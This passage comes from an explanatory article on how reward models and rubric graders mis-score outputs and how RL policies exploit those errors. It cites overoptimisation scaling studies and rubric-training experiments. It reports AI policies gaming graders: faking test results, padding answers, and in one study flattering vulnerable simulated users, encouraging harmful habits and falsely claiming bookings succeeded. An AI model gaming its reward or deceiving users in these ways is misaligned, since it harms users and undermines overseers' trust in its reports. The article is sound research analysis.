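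The two views can both be right about where errors exist and still disagree about which errors matter. To compare them, we need to know how much each over-scored region contributes to the policy's score:

exploitability = over-scoring × ease of reach × share of training

Over-scoring is the extra score the grader gives this kind of output, relative to an ordinary answer to the same prompt, beyond what its true quality justifies. Ease of reach is how often the policy currently produces such output when the prompt allows it. Share of training is the fraction of training prompts that allow it. The product of the three is the amount the region adds to the average score without adding to true quality.

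The product also gives a rough idea of how strongly the error will shift the policy at the start of training. In the simple model that the research group Geodesic uses in *toy models of initialisation effects on rl dynamics*, each update is proportional to how far an output's score exceeds the average, multiplied by the chance of sampling it. Geodesic compares honest work, which scores 0.8 on average because the policy can't do every task, with a hack that always scores 1. Suppose the policy starts by producing honest work 10 per cent of the time, the hack 1 per cent of the time, and outputs that score 0 the rest of the time. The average score is then 0.09, and the first update reinforces honest work almost eight times as strongly as the hack. Once nearly all outputs are honest, however, the average is close to 0.8 and only the hack exceeds it, so long enough training will still favour the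 hack.

Other work also suggests that training favors behavior that is easy to reach from the starting policy. *RL's Razor* (2025) shows that, when outputs are simply right or wrong, a common training method settles under certain conditions on whichever of the best-scoring policies is closest to the starting one. In a toy experiment in *General Exploratory Bonus for Optimistic Exploration in RLHF* (2025), a policy sampled 64 times from 1,000 options at each of 5,000 steps. The best option was so unlikely at the start that the policy never tried it and settled on a worse one.

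The following comparison uses invented numbers, with scores from 0 to 1.

| Over-scored region | Over-scoring | Ease of reach | Share of training | Exploitability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Padding in ordinary answers | 0.05 | 30% | 90% | 0.0135 |
| Standard drug dose for a patient with kidney disease | 0.80 | 50% | 0.2% | 0.0008 |
| Programs that fake their test results | 1.00 | 1% | 10% | 0.0010 |

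Padding has by far the smallest error but the highest exploitability, so with these numbers the rival prediction is right at the start of training. That could change if the policy learns to fake half of its test results, because the figure for the last row would then rise to 0.05, while padding every ordinary answer would raise the first row only to 0.045. A developer therefore has to recalculate the measure during training.

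The rare medical prompts could also overtake padding in exploitability if the same habit is over-scored elsewhere. Giving standard advice without checking for exceptions might be over-scored just as much on 20 rare kinds of prompt, which together make up 4 per cent of training. The habit's exploitability would then be 0.016. So the share of training should include every prompt on which a habit is over-scored, provided that the habit carries over between them. In *Physics of RL*, another toy model, reasoning aimed at the reward must improve performance and carry over between tasks at least as well as task-specific skills do for varied training to favour it.

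An over-scored output can still score below the average for its prompt, and training then makes it rarer even if the product is high. The product also does not account for how much harm an error does, and a wrong dose for one patient may matter more than padding in thousands of answers. The product is useful only if the policy later exploits the regions where the product was highest early in training. A researcher can check this by recording the values before training continues.

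## Training experiments with reward models and simulated users

To check whether a grader scores an output too highly, researchers need a better judge than the grader. People would be the best judges, but tracking true quality throughout a training run takes more human judgements than most researchers can afford. Most therefore use a stand-in, such as a larger reward model or a simulated user, and an experiment can reveal only the errors that its stand-in can detect.

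### A large reward model as the truth

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, treated the scores of a reward model with 6 billion parameters as the true quality of an answer. This model compared pairs of answers written by a GPT-3 model, and the researchers trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on up to 90,000 of its choices. They then optimised against the smaller models using either reinforcement learning or best-of-n sampling, which leaves the policy unchanged, generates n answers to a prompt and keeps the one with the highest score.

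With both methods the smaller model's score kept climbing, while true quality rose and then fell. Gao and colleagues fitted a formula to each curve. Distance, d, is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, and the constants "rise" and "fall" differ between reward models:

best-of-n: gain in true quality = d × (rise − fall × d)

reinforcement learning: gain in true quality = d × (rise − fall × ln d)

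Suppose rise is 1 and fall is 0.2. Best-of-n sampling then improves true quality most at a distance of 2.5, where the gain is 1.25 standard deviations. Reaching that distance takes about 1,400 samples per prompt. At a distance of 5 the whole gain would be gone, but that would take around 200 billion samples. The researchers chose the best-of-n formula after looking at up to 1,000 samples per prompt, and it still fitted when they checked it with 60,000.

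Ordinary selection error can't explain the fall, because quality keeps rising with the score when a grader's errors are independent of quality and normally distributed. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to answers unlike those the small model was trained on. Staleness can't be the cause in the best-of-n result, because every answer came from the starting model, which had also written the answers in the comparisons. The chosen answers were rare ones with extreme scores, so the result fits the prediction about extremes. Gui and colleagues seldom found top-scoring outputs that were worse than average, but quality can fall a long way from its peak before it drops below average.

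The "fall" shrank smoothly as the reward model's parameter count grew. More data also helped, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did little better than chance. Using four times as many comparisons improved true quality substantially, while going through the same comparisons four times left it unchanged. The size of the policy mattered less. A policy with 6 billion parameters gained less from training than one with 1.2 billion because it started out better, but both peaked at almost the same distance.

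A KL penalty had much the same effect as stopping training early. At any given KL distance from the starting model, the penalty raised the grader's score but left true quality unchanged, which widened the gap between them. Gao and colleagues warn that this finding may depend on their training settings.

Their formula also gives an estimate of the gain from replacing stale reward models. Suppose a developer divides the distance d into k equal steps and trains a new reward model before each one. If the constants stay the same and the distances add up, true quality improves by fall × d × ln k more than it would with a single reward model. Four steps would add about 1.4 × fall × d. The experiments did not test this.

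The large reward model had learnt from human comparisons, so if annotators liked long answers too much, it probably did too, and the experiments counted that preference as true quality. The experiments therefore can't detect preferences shared by the annotators and the model, which are the basis for the rival prediction that the errors which matter most occur on ordinary prompts. Gao and colleagues mention seeing this problem in other experiments, where optimised policies wrote very long answers to questions that needed short ones.

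### What later experiments changed

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) looked for the same pattern in methods that train the policy directly on comparisons, without a separate reward model. Quality, as judged by GPT-4, again rose and then fell. The reinforcement-learning formula fitted the results well, but a quadratic in d, the form of the best-of-n formula, fitted about equally well, so the rise and fall is better established than the exact formula.

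Gao and colleagues found no simple rule for the effect of data, but Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) propose one in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*. In a simplified model, they prove that the best achievable gain grows with the square root of either the KL divergence or the logarithm of the number of comparisons, whichever is smaller. Going from a thousand comparisons to a million would raise the limit set by the data by only about 41 per cent. Under this result, a developer with more data can also let the policy move further, but only in proportion to the logarithm of the number of comparisons.

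Aouad and colleagues treated a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the truth and tested the rule on smaller reward models of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. They used best-of-n sampling and a reweighting of sampled answers, and did not train a policy. When the labels contained no random noise, the square root of the logarithm explained 97 to 99 per cent of the variation in peak quality. The plain logarithm did almost as well, and for the smallest reward model the data couldn't show which fit better.

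Each prompt came with 300 comparisons, so larger datasets also covered more prompts, from two in the smallest to a thousand in the largest. Some of the improvement may have come from seeing more kinds of prompt, as the prediction about transfer implies, and some from having more comparisons. The experiment doesn't show how much each contributed.

### Errors among the best answers

*Chasing the Tail* asks which of a grader's mistakes do the most damage. Its theorem ranks the starting model's answers to a prompt from 0, the worst, to 1, the best, and supposes that the grader gives out the same set of ranks in the wrong order. The KL divergence of the trained policy then depends only on β, the strength of the penalty, whatever the mistakes are. Its average true rank is

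∫ q(u) × e^(u ÷ β) du ÷ (β × (e^(1 ÷ β) − 1))

where the integral runs from 0 to 1 and q(u) is the true rank of the answer that the grader places at u. The weight e^(u ÷ β) comes from the formula for the trained policy, and it makes errors near the top of the grader's ranking count for far more than errors near the bottom.

A grader that reverses the order of the best tenth of answers makes the same number of mistakes, of the same size, as one that reverses the worst tenth. According to the formula, though, the first grader causes a larger loss of quality, by a factor of e^((1 − c) ÷ β), where c is the share of answers reversed. With c and β both at 0.1, that factor is about 8,100. The table gives the trained policy's average true rank as a percentage.

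| Grader's mistake | β = 0.1 | β = 0.05 | β = 0.02 | β = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.0 | 95.0 | 98.0 | 99.0 |
| Worst tenth reversed | 90.0 | 95.0 | 98.0 | 99.0 |
| Best tenth reversed | 89.0 | 92.3 | 91.9 | 91.0 |
| Best half reversed | 59.5 | 55.0 | 52.0 | 51.0 |

If the grader ranks the best tenth of answers in reverse order, quality peaks and then declines as the penalty weakens, much as in Gao's experiments. The decline is mild because the policy ends up producing the answer the grader ranks first, which is still better than 90 per cent of the others. Quality collapses only if the reversal extends much further down the ranking.

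The comparison is also more favorable to graders than reality is, because answers from the worst tenth stay in the worst tenth when their order changes. A real grader can give a top score to a bad answer, such as a program that just prints the expected test results. The theorem gives such an error full weight because its weights follow the grader's ranking, but neither grader in the comparison makes this kind of error. A grader has to be accurate about the answers it scores highly, which may include some of the worst answers.

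In the paper's training experiments, GPT-4.1 wrote a rubric for each prompt, then revised it after comparing two answers to identify what made one better. The researchers varied the quality of those answers. "Good" ones came from Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, "very good" ones from the stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro, and the most diverse set from several strong models. GPT-4.1-mini applied the rubrics during training, and GPT-4.1 judged the trained policy by comparing its answers with those of Qwen3-8B, a more fully trained version of the same model.

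| Rubric based on | Win rate, general (%) | Win rate, health (%) | Win rate, finance (%) | Accuracy on strong answers (%) | Accuracy on weak answers (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt alone | 31.3 | 21.7 | 37.2 | 40.3 | 66.2 |
| One good pair | 33.5 | 22.4 | 39.1 | 42.2 | 67.9 |
| One very good pair | 36.8 | 26.5 | 42.2 | 45.8 | 66.7 |
| Four very good pairs | 38.7 | 31.4 | 48.9 | 49.2 | 68.9 |
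| Four very good, diverse pairs | 39.7 | 34.4 | 49.6 | 47.9 | 69.8 |

The last two columns show how often the rubric agreed with GPT-4.1 about which of two answers was better. Among the rubrics revised with a single pair, the one revised with the very good pair was more accurate on strong answers and, if anything, less accurate on weak ones. It also led to clearly better policies in all three fields. Each accuracy figure typically varies by about 1.5 points by chance, so this pattern is only suggestive.

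The revised rubrics may also have improved the policy by passing on knowledge contained in Gemini 2.5 Pro's very good answers. In one medical case, the revised rubric required the answer to say that the patient needed an urgent scan. But passing on knowledge is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because training the policy to imitate Gemini 2.5 Pro's answers gave a win rate of only 25.8 per cent in health, compared with 34.4 per cent from the best rubrics.

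Accuracy was much lower on strong answers than on weak ones. This supports the prediction about extremes only weakly, because strong answers are harder to tell apart and the researchers counted ties as mistakes. Longer training runs in health and finance provide better evidence. With the original rubrics, or rubrics revised only once, win rates and scores on professional benchmarks peaked early and then dropped sharply, but the drop came much later with the diverse set. By then the policy had also moved far from where it started, so staleness could have contributed. Gao's best-of-n result is therefore the cleaner test.

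### When two per cent of users reward harm

None of these experiments tests whether training will find an error that affects only a few prompts. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) come closest in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. They trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small chat model from Meta, on ratings from simulated users, played in most settings by another copy of the same model. After each round, they labeled the best-rated sixteenth of conversations thumbs-up and the worst-rated sixteenth thumbs-down, and trained on both.

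| Setting | Fault in the feedback | What the policy learnt |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy | Users with a harmful habit reward encouragement | To encourage the habit |
| Booking | Users can't see that the booking tool has failed | To claim success, or to talk the user out of booking |
| Advice | Users who take a harmful step enjoy it and give higher ratings | To leave out the drawbacks |
| Politics | Users reward agreement | To agree even with extreme views |

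At first every simulated user had the fault. Safety training had made nearly all of the starting model's replies harmless, but harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds and became more extreme. In one therapy conversation, the trained model praised a pharmacist's plan to take medicines from work and sell them to pay for gambling. Versions of Google's Gemma 2 with up to 27 billion parameters also became more harmful under the same training.

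Williams and colleagues then made the therapy setting more realistic by giving most users sound judgement. Even when only 2 per cent of users rewarded harmful encouragement, the policy learnt to give it to them and still gave the other 98 per cent appropriate advice. It could tell the two groups apart because each prompt included notes that described vulnerable users as gullible or dependent on the chatbot, and the rest as independent.

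Follow-up experiments changed these cues. When the notes differed only in the user's favourite colour, red for vulnerable users and blue for the others, the policy learnt to target the red group even faster. The researchers suspect that the word "gullible" had made the model more careful. In the hardest version, both groups began with identical prompts, so the policy could distinguish them only from the conversation. It behaved harmfully in 75 per cent of conversations with vulnerable users and 20 per cent of those with the others. Half the users in these follow-ups were vulnerable, so the results don't show that the policy could find a vulnerable 2 per cent without a written cue.

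Standard evaluations of flattery and toxic language did not detect the problem. Policies trained only on vulnerable users often scored no worse than the starting model, and the differences disappeared when just 2 per cent of users were vulnerable. The test questions contained none of the cues that triggered the behaviour. Reading a random sample of conversations might also have missed it, since a sample of 50 would have about a 36 per cent chance of including no vulnerable user. Adding safety examples to the training data improved the evaluation scores but hardly reduced the harm. When the researchers used GPT-4o-mini to remove harmful conversations from training, the booking policy stopped lying about successful bookings but learnt to steer users away from booking.

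This is good evidence that an error doesn't have to be common for training to exploit it. It also confirms that the exploitability measure needs recalculating during training. Before training, a fault that affected 2 per cent of prompts and rewarded replies the model almost never gave would have scored close to zero. The model seems to have reached those replies in small steps, each a little more encouraging than the last. The choice of training data probably helped too, because the researchers kept only the top-rated sixteenth of conversations. If vulnerable users gave the highest ratings, 2 per cent of conversations could have supplied up to 32 per cent of the positive examples. A rare error may matter less under a method that learns from every conversation.

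The feedback in this experiment was wrong for one group and right for the other, much as a bookmaker's odds might be generous in one small division and accurate everywhere else. The experiment therefore does not test pooled pricing, in which the grader would have scored encouragement the same for both groups and the policy would have had no reason to distinguish them. Williams and colleagues point out that paid annotators are harder to target, because the policy normally knows nothing about who will judge its answer.

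The experiment has other limits. The users were language models following instructions, and nobody knows how many real people would reward such replies. The researchers themselves wrote the cues into the prompts, and they used GPT-4o-mini to decide which replies were harmful. They also gave the other 98 per cent of users sound judgement, so the policy had no common error to exploit. The experiment shows that a policy can find a rare error, but not whether rare errors do more damage than common ones.

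### Length, formatting and common words

The best-known common error concerns length. Singhal and colleagues found in 2023 that reward models often gave higher scores to long answers, whether or not they were more helpful. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) traces this to the training comparisons, in which longer answers are over-represented among those annotators chose. Formatting has similar effects. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) measures how much extra paragraphs, bold type and exclamation marks, as in "Sure!", raise reward models' scores.

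Reward models still prefer longer answers after several years of attempts to remove this preference. In *One Bias After Another* (2026), the rank correlation between an answer's length and its score ranged from 0.27 to 0.37. This doesn't prove the scores are wrong, since a longer answer may be better because it covers more. *BiasReducer* (2026) builds a stricter test from human votes, keeping only pairs in which the losing answer was at least 1.3 times as long as the winner and had at least as much formatting. A reward model that does badly on these pairs relies too much on appearance. The test can't show how often this leads to the wrong choice overall, because it leaves out all the pairs in which the longer answer deserved to win.

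These errors fit the rival prediction, but there is less support for its claim that correcting for length and flattery would remove most of the excess score. In the 2024 experiments without a separate reward model, correcting for length changed the trade-off between quality and distance from the starting model. However, *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* reports that the correction did not prevent the eventual decline in quality and might have made it worse. Smaller models relied more on length than larger ones. If these results hold for reward models, relying on length is a common error but not the main reason quality falls. The experiments did not correct for flattery, so they test only part of the prediction.

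Reward models may also give common words higher scores. In *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) had ten reward models score every entry in their vocabularies as an answer to "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" More common words scored higher in eight of the models. Positive words tend to be common, and after the researchers controlled for this, the effect remained clear in five. It was clear in eight models when the question asked for the worst thing, but in only two when it asked for the best. Scores may therefore partly reflect how often a word appears in ordinary text, which has little to do with its merit as an answer. One-word answers are unusual, though, and nobody has shown that the effect carries over to full paragraphs.

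In the same study, the models ranked more than 7,000 people, things and ideas listed on Wikipedia. Five ranked "Unconditional love" first, but one ranked "Sports bra" first and another the book "Gödel, Escher, Bach". A policy trained hard enough against either of those two models would learn to give that model's odd top-ranked item. The models agreed with a public ranking slightly better on the 100 items people rated highest than on the 100 they rated lowest, although agreement was weak in both groups. The odd top-ranked items are more relevant to the prediction about extremes, because it concerns the items that the grader, not the public, rates highest.

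### The same answer in different words

Reward models can also score an answer differently when only its wording changes. *reWordBench* (2025) altered the examples in a standard test and found large drops in accuracy for reward models of different types and sizes. Natural changes such as paraphrases lowered accuracy less than deliberately awkward ones, some of which pushed it below chance.

*Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026) searched for the most damaging paraphrases. The researchers found the words that most affected each score, asked GPT-4o to replace them without changing the meaning, and repeated this up to 15 times. On ordinary conversations from Anthropic's harmlessness data, this reversed 41.0 per cent of one leading reward model's correct choices and 37.8 per cent of another's. Some reversals may be fair, because the rewriting could alter an answer's tone. In a published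 example, a calm suggestion about drinking less became a chatty reply that began with "Wow".

Adding a sentence worked nearly as well. When the researchers added a warning to the better answer, such as a note that it might be harmful, and praise to the worse one, the two models reversed 36.0 and 33.1 per cent of their correct choices. A policy would have no reason to add warnings to its own good answers, so these figures overstate what it could gain from praise alone.

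The search also relied on the reward model's internal calculations, which the policy has no access to. But a policy that produces dozens of versions of an answer to each prompt carries out a cruder search, and training reinforces whichever wording scores best. If the versions are equally good, this inflates the score without making the answers worse. Training does harm when favoured wording lets a worse answer outscore a better one, and these reversals show that this can happen on ordinary prompts, where reward models have plenty of data.

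## Training experiments with rubric graders

A rubric grader judges each criterion separately, so researchers can check each credit a policy earns. Mahmoud and colleagues did this throughout training in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model, on about 12,500 medical and 19,800 science prompts. The rubrics came from RubricHub, a public collection written by language models. In each field, they did one run with a weak grader, GPT-4o-mini, and one with a strong grader, GPT-OSS-120B, and kept all other settings the same.

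### The panel and the exploitation rate

A panel of three frontier models, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, judged the same answers against the same rubrics. The graders and the panel had identical instructions, which told them to credit a criterion only if the answer met every part of it.

The panel is an imperfect stand-in for human experts. Mahmoud and colleagues compared it with experts' verdicts on about 6,400 criteria, using a measure of agreement that runs from 0 to 100 and gives equal weight to met and unmet criteria. Panel members scored between 79 and 81. The weak grader scored 76 in medicine and 75 in science, while the strong grader scored 80 in both. So when the strong grader and the panel disagree, it is unclear which is right.

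Every 25 training steps, the researchers used 300 test prompts to identify criteria that the grader now credited but had not at the previous check. The exploitation rate is the share of these new credits, by weight, that all three panel members reject. If the new credits have a total weight of 40 and the panel unanimously rejects credits with a weight of 26, the rate is 65 per cent.

| Grader and field | False credits before training (% of all judgements) | Rejected share of new credits during training (%) |
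|---|---|---|
| Weak, medicine | 10.3 | 39, rising to 65 |
| Weak, science | 19.8 | 63, rising to 75 |
| Strong, medicine | 4.8 | 15 to 21, no upward trend |
| Strong, science | 5.5 | 19 to 28, no upward trend |

The two columns are not directly comparable. The first shows credits that a majority of the panel rejected, as a share of all judgements, including the many where the grader gave no credit. The second shows the share of new credits that all three panel members rejected.

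The apparent jump in medicine from 10 to 39 per cent may have little to do with training, because the denominator changed. The panel credited the untrained model with about 25 per cent of the rubrics' weight. If it credited a similar share of the criteria, the weak grader must have credited about 28 per cent of them. False credits, at 10.3 per cent of all criteria, would then already be 37 per cent of everything the weak grader credited, close to the 39 per cent at the first check. The same rough calculation for science gives 43 per cent, well below 63. New credits probably include more borderline cases, on which a grader errs more often.

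The rise within each run is better evidence, because the measure stays the same. Some rise might occur without exploitation, since a policy runs out of criteria it can easily learn to meet, and random changes in the grader's verdicts then account for a larger share of the new credits. But the panel's scores suggest that the medical policy trained with the weak grader got worse after step 250. They rose from 0.25 to 0.38 by that step, then fell to 0.36 by step 450, while the weak grader's scores kept rising.

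Scores on HealthBench, a separate medical test with rubrics written by doctors, followed the same pattern. The policy trained with the weak grader improved from 21.4 to 29.3 per cent by step 200, then fell to 27.7. The policy trained with the strong grader finished at 31.6. Each of these results comes from a single training run. Larger policies, with 14 and 32 billion parameters, earned higher scores from the panel, but their exploitation rates also started near 39 per cent and rose by about 25 points.

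Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Dropout*, found a steeper decline with the same weak grader and training rubrics. They used Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the reference and Qwen3-8B as the policy. On science questions outside the training data, the reference score peaked at 67.5 per cent, then fell about 22 points by step 600. By then, the weak grader wrongly gave credit in 43.4 per cent of all judgements in science and 41.5 per cent in medicine, and wrongly withheld it in at most 2.5 per cent.

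These figures have the same denominator as the 19.8 and 10.3 per cent in the table, but the policy, test rubrics and reference differ, so subtracting one from the other would exaggerate the effect of training. In Yang's medical run, the gap between the two judges' scores grew from 29 to 44 points, so most of the disagreement was there from early on.

### Average accuracy as a guide

Mahmoud and colleagues compared only two graders, and the more accurate one trained the better policy. When more graders are compared, accuracy predicts policy quality less reliably. Plesner, Northcutt and colleagues (2026), in *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough*, trained policies with up to twelve graders on medical, legal and financial tasks and had three frontier models score the results. On HealthBench, a policy trained with GPT-OSS-20B scored 0.37 and one trained with Grok 4.20 scored 0.46, even though GPT-OSS-20B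 agreed better with the frontier models. A policy trained with Gemma 4 26B, which costs about 45 cents per thousand tasks, scored 0.45.

Very weak graders could still do harm, and one left the smallest policy well below its starting score. Average accuracy therefore helps rule out bad graders but is a poor guide to choosing among decent ones. This could be because where a grader errs matters more than how often, although Plesner and colleagues did not examine which errors caused which results. Their frontier models also used rubrics to score the policies, so the study can't detect damage that the rubrics don't cover.

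### Criteria with several parts

Mahmoud and colleagues collected all 53,447 false credits from their four runs. For each one, GPT-5.4 read the explanations from the grader and the panel and wrote a sentence on what had gone wrong. A smaller model then sorted the sentences into categories.

| What the grader overlooked | Share of false credits (%) |
|---|---|
| One part of a compound criterion was missing | 32.9 |
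| The answer listed too few items | 3.1 |
| The answer only implied the required claim | 17.9 |
| The claim lacked a required reason or qualification | 16.6 |
| The answer gave a related but different concept | 8.3 |
| The answer matched only the general topic | 21.1 |

The largest category, 32.9 per cent of the errors, seems to support the prediction about combination, that graders give credit too easily when a criterion has several parts. The graders made this mistake despite explicit instructions to check every part. How strongly the figure supports the prediction depends on how many of the criteria had several parts, which Mahmoud and colleagues do not report.

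Other medical rubrics give a rough guide to the share of RubricHub's criteria that are compound, meaning that they bundle several requirements. *Are We Grading Properly?* (Dixit and Hosseini, 2026) used five models to look for compound criteria in HealthBench Professional, a test written by doctors. The models' estimates of the share ranged from 11.4 to 29.6 per cent. A rule-based search of another medical test found 25.8 per cent. If the share in RubricHub were 11.4 per cent, a compound criterion would be almost four times as likely as a simple one to produce a false credit of any kind, but only 1.2 times as likely if the share were 29.6 per cent.

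RubricHub may well have more compound criteria than that. Yang and colleagues reproduce one of its medical rubrics, and at least six of the 16 criteria in it ask for two or more things. One requires the answer to say that an elbow injury becomes less common after age 5 and very rare after age 7. If compound criteria were this common across the whole collection, they would be no more error-prone than the rest. But a missing reason or qualification is arguably a missing part too, and counting those cases would raise the compound share of errors to about half.

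The prediction remains untested because Mahmoud and colleagues did not also ask the graders about each part of a compound criterion separately. There is also no sign that policies exploit compound criteria more than others. If they did, the share of errors with a missing part should have grown during training, but it hardly changed.

### A stable mix of errors

The shares changed little during training and were similar across both fields and both graders, although the weak grader gave about seven times as many false credits. Mahmoud and colleagues infer that the errors reflect basic limits of checking answers against rubrics rather than blind spots of one model.

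This is slight evidence against local weak spots. If training had pushed the policy into a few badly graded niches, the kinds of error common in those niches should have become more frequent. The runs instead produced more of the same errors, which fits the rival prediction about common faults.

However, the categories could not show whether failures were concentrated in one subject, because Mahmoud and colleagues instructed GPT-5.4 to describe each failure without mentioning the topic. A thousand missing conditions spread across all of medicine would look the same as a thousand in answers about drug doses.

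Graders can also make the same kinds of error in different places. *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (Peng, Qi and colleagues, 2026) compared frontier models' verdicts with human verdicts on research reports and coding sessions. One of the models' two main faults was accepting partial evidence as full compliance, even though the researchers had removed criteria that combined several independent conditions. Yet for three leading models, the sets of wrong verdicts overlapped by only 16 per cent on average for the reports and 21 per cent for the coding sessions. Error rates for each subject, measured at several points in training, would show whether a policy is moving towards a particular grader's weak spots, which the sorted false credits can't show.

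Experiments with planted faults show more clearly which errors a policy learns to exploit. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* added a bonus to the score whenever an answer had a chosen feature: particular words, a blessing, self-praise or a certain layout. It tested each of these four features on general instructions and on medical questions, making eight faults in total. The policy exploited six of them, starting between step 68 and step 478.

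The policy found a fault sooner if the feature already tended to accompany good answers. The researchers compared the odds of the feature appearing in good and bad answers early in training. Exploitation began at steps 68 and 116 where the odds were slightly higher in good answers, but not until steps 460 and 478 where the odds in good answers were only a little over half those in bad answers. The policy never exploited the bonus for blessings in general instructions or the one for layout in medical answers. The researchers suspect that it produced those features too rarely to discover the reward.

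These results support an exploitability measure that includes how easily a fault can be reached. They also suggest that a fault is easier to find when the feature it rewards tends to accompany good work. But every bonus applied to all prompts in its dataset, so the experiment doesn't show what happens when a fault affects only rare prompts.

### Rubrics that reward inclusion

A policy can also exploit a rubric that the grader applies correctly. Mahmoud and colleagues had a language model classify 12,956 RubricHub criteria from 500 prompts. Criteria that reward an answer for containing something, such as three symptoms or advice to see a doctor, carried 90.2 per cent of the weight, while criteria about avoiding faults, such as false statements or invented details, carried 8.6 per cent. People who write rubrics can list what a good answer should mention much more easily than they can list all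 the ways it could go wrong.

In the medical run with the strong grader, the policy learnt to include more in its answers. It met 42.5 per cent of the inclusion criteria by weight, up from 27.6, while its score for avoiding faults fell from 51.6 to 49.6 per cent. The average answer grew from about 2,100 characters to 5,800. Three judge models preferred the trained policy on 85.8 per cent of prompts when they used the rubrics, but preferred the untrained one on 78.4 per cent when they judged without them.

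| Quality, rated from 1 to 7 without a rubric | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

Training with the strong grader still lowered overall quality, by about 1 point in medicine and 0.31 in science, but less than training with the weak grader, which lowered it by 2.26 and 1.65 points.

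The judges without rubrics were told to rate conciseness and pay special attention to factual errors, so they were likely to mark down long answers containing mistakes. The result also varies by field. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, a 2026 paper on rubric training, had two models compare answers without such a rubric. Both models preferred the untrained policy in medicine and the trained one in writing and dialogue. In science, one preferred the trained policy almost every time, while the other chose the untrained one in 90 per cent of comparisons.

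Mahmoud and colleagues acknowledge that they found a correlation and did not test whether the imbalance in the rubrics caused the decline. Ryu, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Eat Your Precision*, provide better evidence by changing the reward while using the same policy model and the same collection of rubrics. Their grader checks each sentence of an answer and calculates precision, the share of sentences that are both correct and needed. The reward combines precision with coverage, the weighted share of criteria met:

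reward = 2 × precision × coverage ÷ (precision + coverage)

Under the new reward, an answer with coverage of 0.8 and precision of 0.3 scores 0.44. Padding that raises coverage to 0.9 but lowers precision to 0.25 reduces the score to 0.39. The formula can also give more weight to either coverage or precision. On medical prompts, the policy trained with the ordinary reward beat the untrained one in 10.6 per cent of comparisons. The policy trained with the new reward won 68.0 per cent, with similar coverage and much shorter answers. Ryu and colleagues used the same judging instructions as Mahmoud, which favour the qualities that the new reward adds, but the trained policy also stayed ahead under other instructions.

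The imbalance affects nearly every prompt, so this strongly supports the rival prediction that common errors do the most damage. The imbalance has little to do with pooled pricing, because a grader that judged every rare case perfectly would still reward padding if the rubric rewarded it.

### How criteria add up

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* attributes part of the problem to how graders add up criteria. With a weighted sum, a policy can miss the one decision that matters and recover the points on easier items. The researchers tested this before any training by editing a model's answers to 300 clinical cases. Naming an extra item without discussing it raised the reward by 7.3 points. Deleting the key advice lowered it by 0.9 points, about as much as paraphrasing an answer changed it.

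They then trained Qwen3-4B on medical rubrics. Its HealthBench score rose from 26.6 to 32.1, but its score on separate doctor-written criteria for whether the answer suited the patient fell from 54.1 to 26.0. The trained model wrote almost 11,000 characters in response to a prompt that mentioned only a baby's fever, and it failed both of the doctors' criteria for that case.

Making answers 42 per cent shorter did not change the second score, so length alone was not the problem. This is evidence against the rival prediction's claim that correcting for length and flattery would remove most of the excess. When the researchers grouped the criteria without rewording them, and gave credit only if every criterion in a group was met, the policy recovered about a third of the loss.

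Compound rubric criteria may lead to more false credits, but splitting them lets a policy collect points for the easy parts. When Dixit and Hosseini split criteria that required "all of the following" and graded the same answers again, scores in the affected conversations rose by 18.9 points because incomplete answers now earned partial credit. Bookmakers don't face this tradeoff with combined bets, which pay nothing if one leg loses.

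### A signal for when to stop training

Checking every new credit with three frontier models is expensive. Mahmoud and colleagues therefore propose the self-internalization gap, which needs no other judge. At each check, they show the policy the rubric and sample ten answers to each prompt. They then calculate how probable the policy finds each answer with the rubric in view and without it:

gap = average log-probability per token without the rubric − average with the rubric

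A token is a word or part of a word. If the averages are −1.1 without the rubric and −0.8 with it, the gap is −0.3, so hiding the rubric makes each token about 26 per cent less likely on average. A gap closer to zero means that the policy has come to write without the rubric much as it would with it.

Answers written with the rubric in view make a good target because the panel rates them highly. Even the untrained model scored 0.75 in medicine when it could see the rubric, about twice the best score that the policy trained with the weak grader achieved without the rubric.

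In all four runs, the gap rose and fell with the panel's score, with correlations between 0.91 and 0.97, and the two peaked within 100 training steps of each other. The training grader's own score peaked at or near the end of every run, so with the weak grader it did not show that the policy had stopped improving. Using the gap to decide when to stop training had only a modest benefit, though. For the three sizes of policy trained on medical prompts with the weak grader, stopping at the gap's peak lost at most 0.13 points of the panel's score out of 100, compared with 0.45 to 1.81 points when stopping at the peak of the training grader's score.

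The gap also doesn't measure what the rubric leaves out. In the medical run with the strong grader, the judges without rubrics preferred the untrained model, but the gap kept narrowing until the end of training, so a developer who relied on it would have kept training.

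## Faults traced to rewards in released models

Developers sometimes trace a strange habit in a released model to the reward that caused it. OpenAI has published two such accounts. The fault began in a small optional feature in one case and in ordinary conversation in the other.

### Goblins in an optional personality

After OpenAI released GPT-5.1 in November 2025, users complained that ChatGPT had become oddly familiar in tone. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) says staff checked for verbal tics and found that use of "goblin" had risen by 175 per cent and "gremlin" by 52 per cent, mostly in metaphors. The rise did not seem alarming until GPT-5.4 brought a larger one in March 2026.

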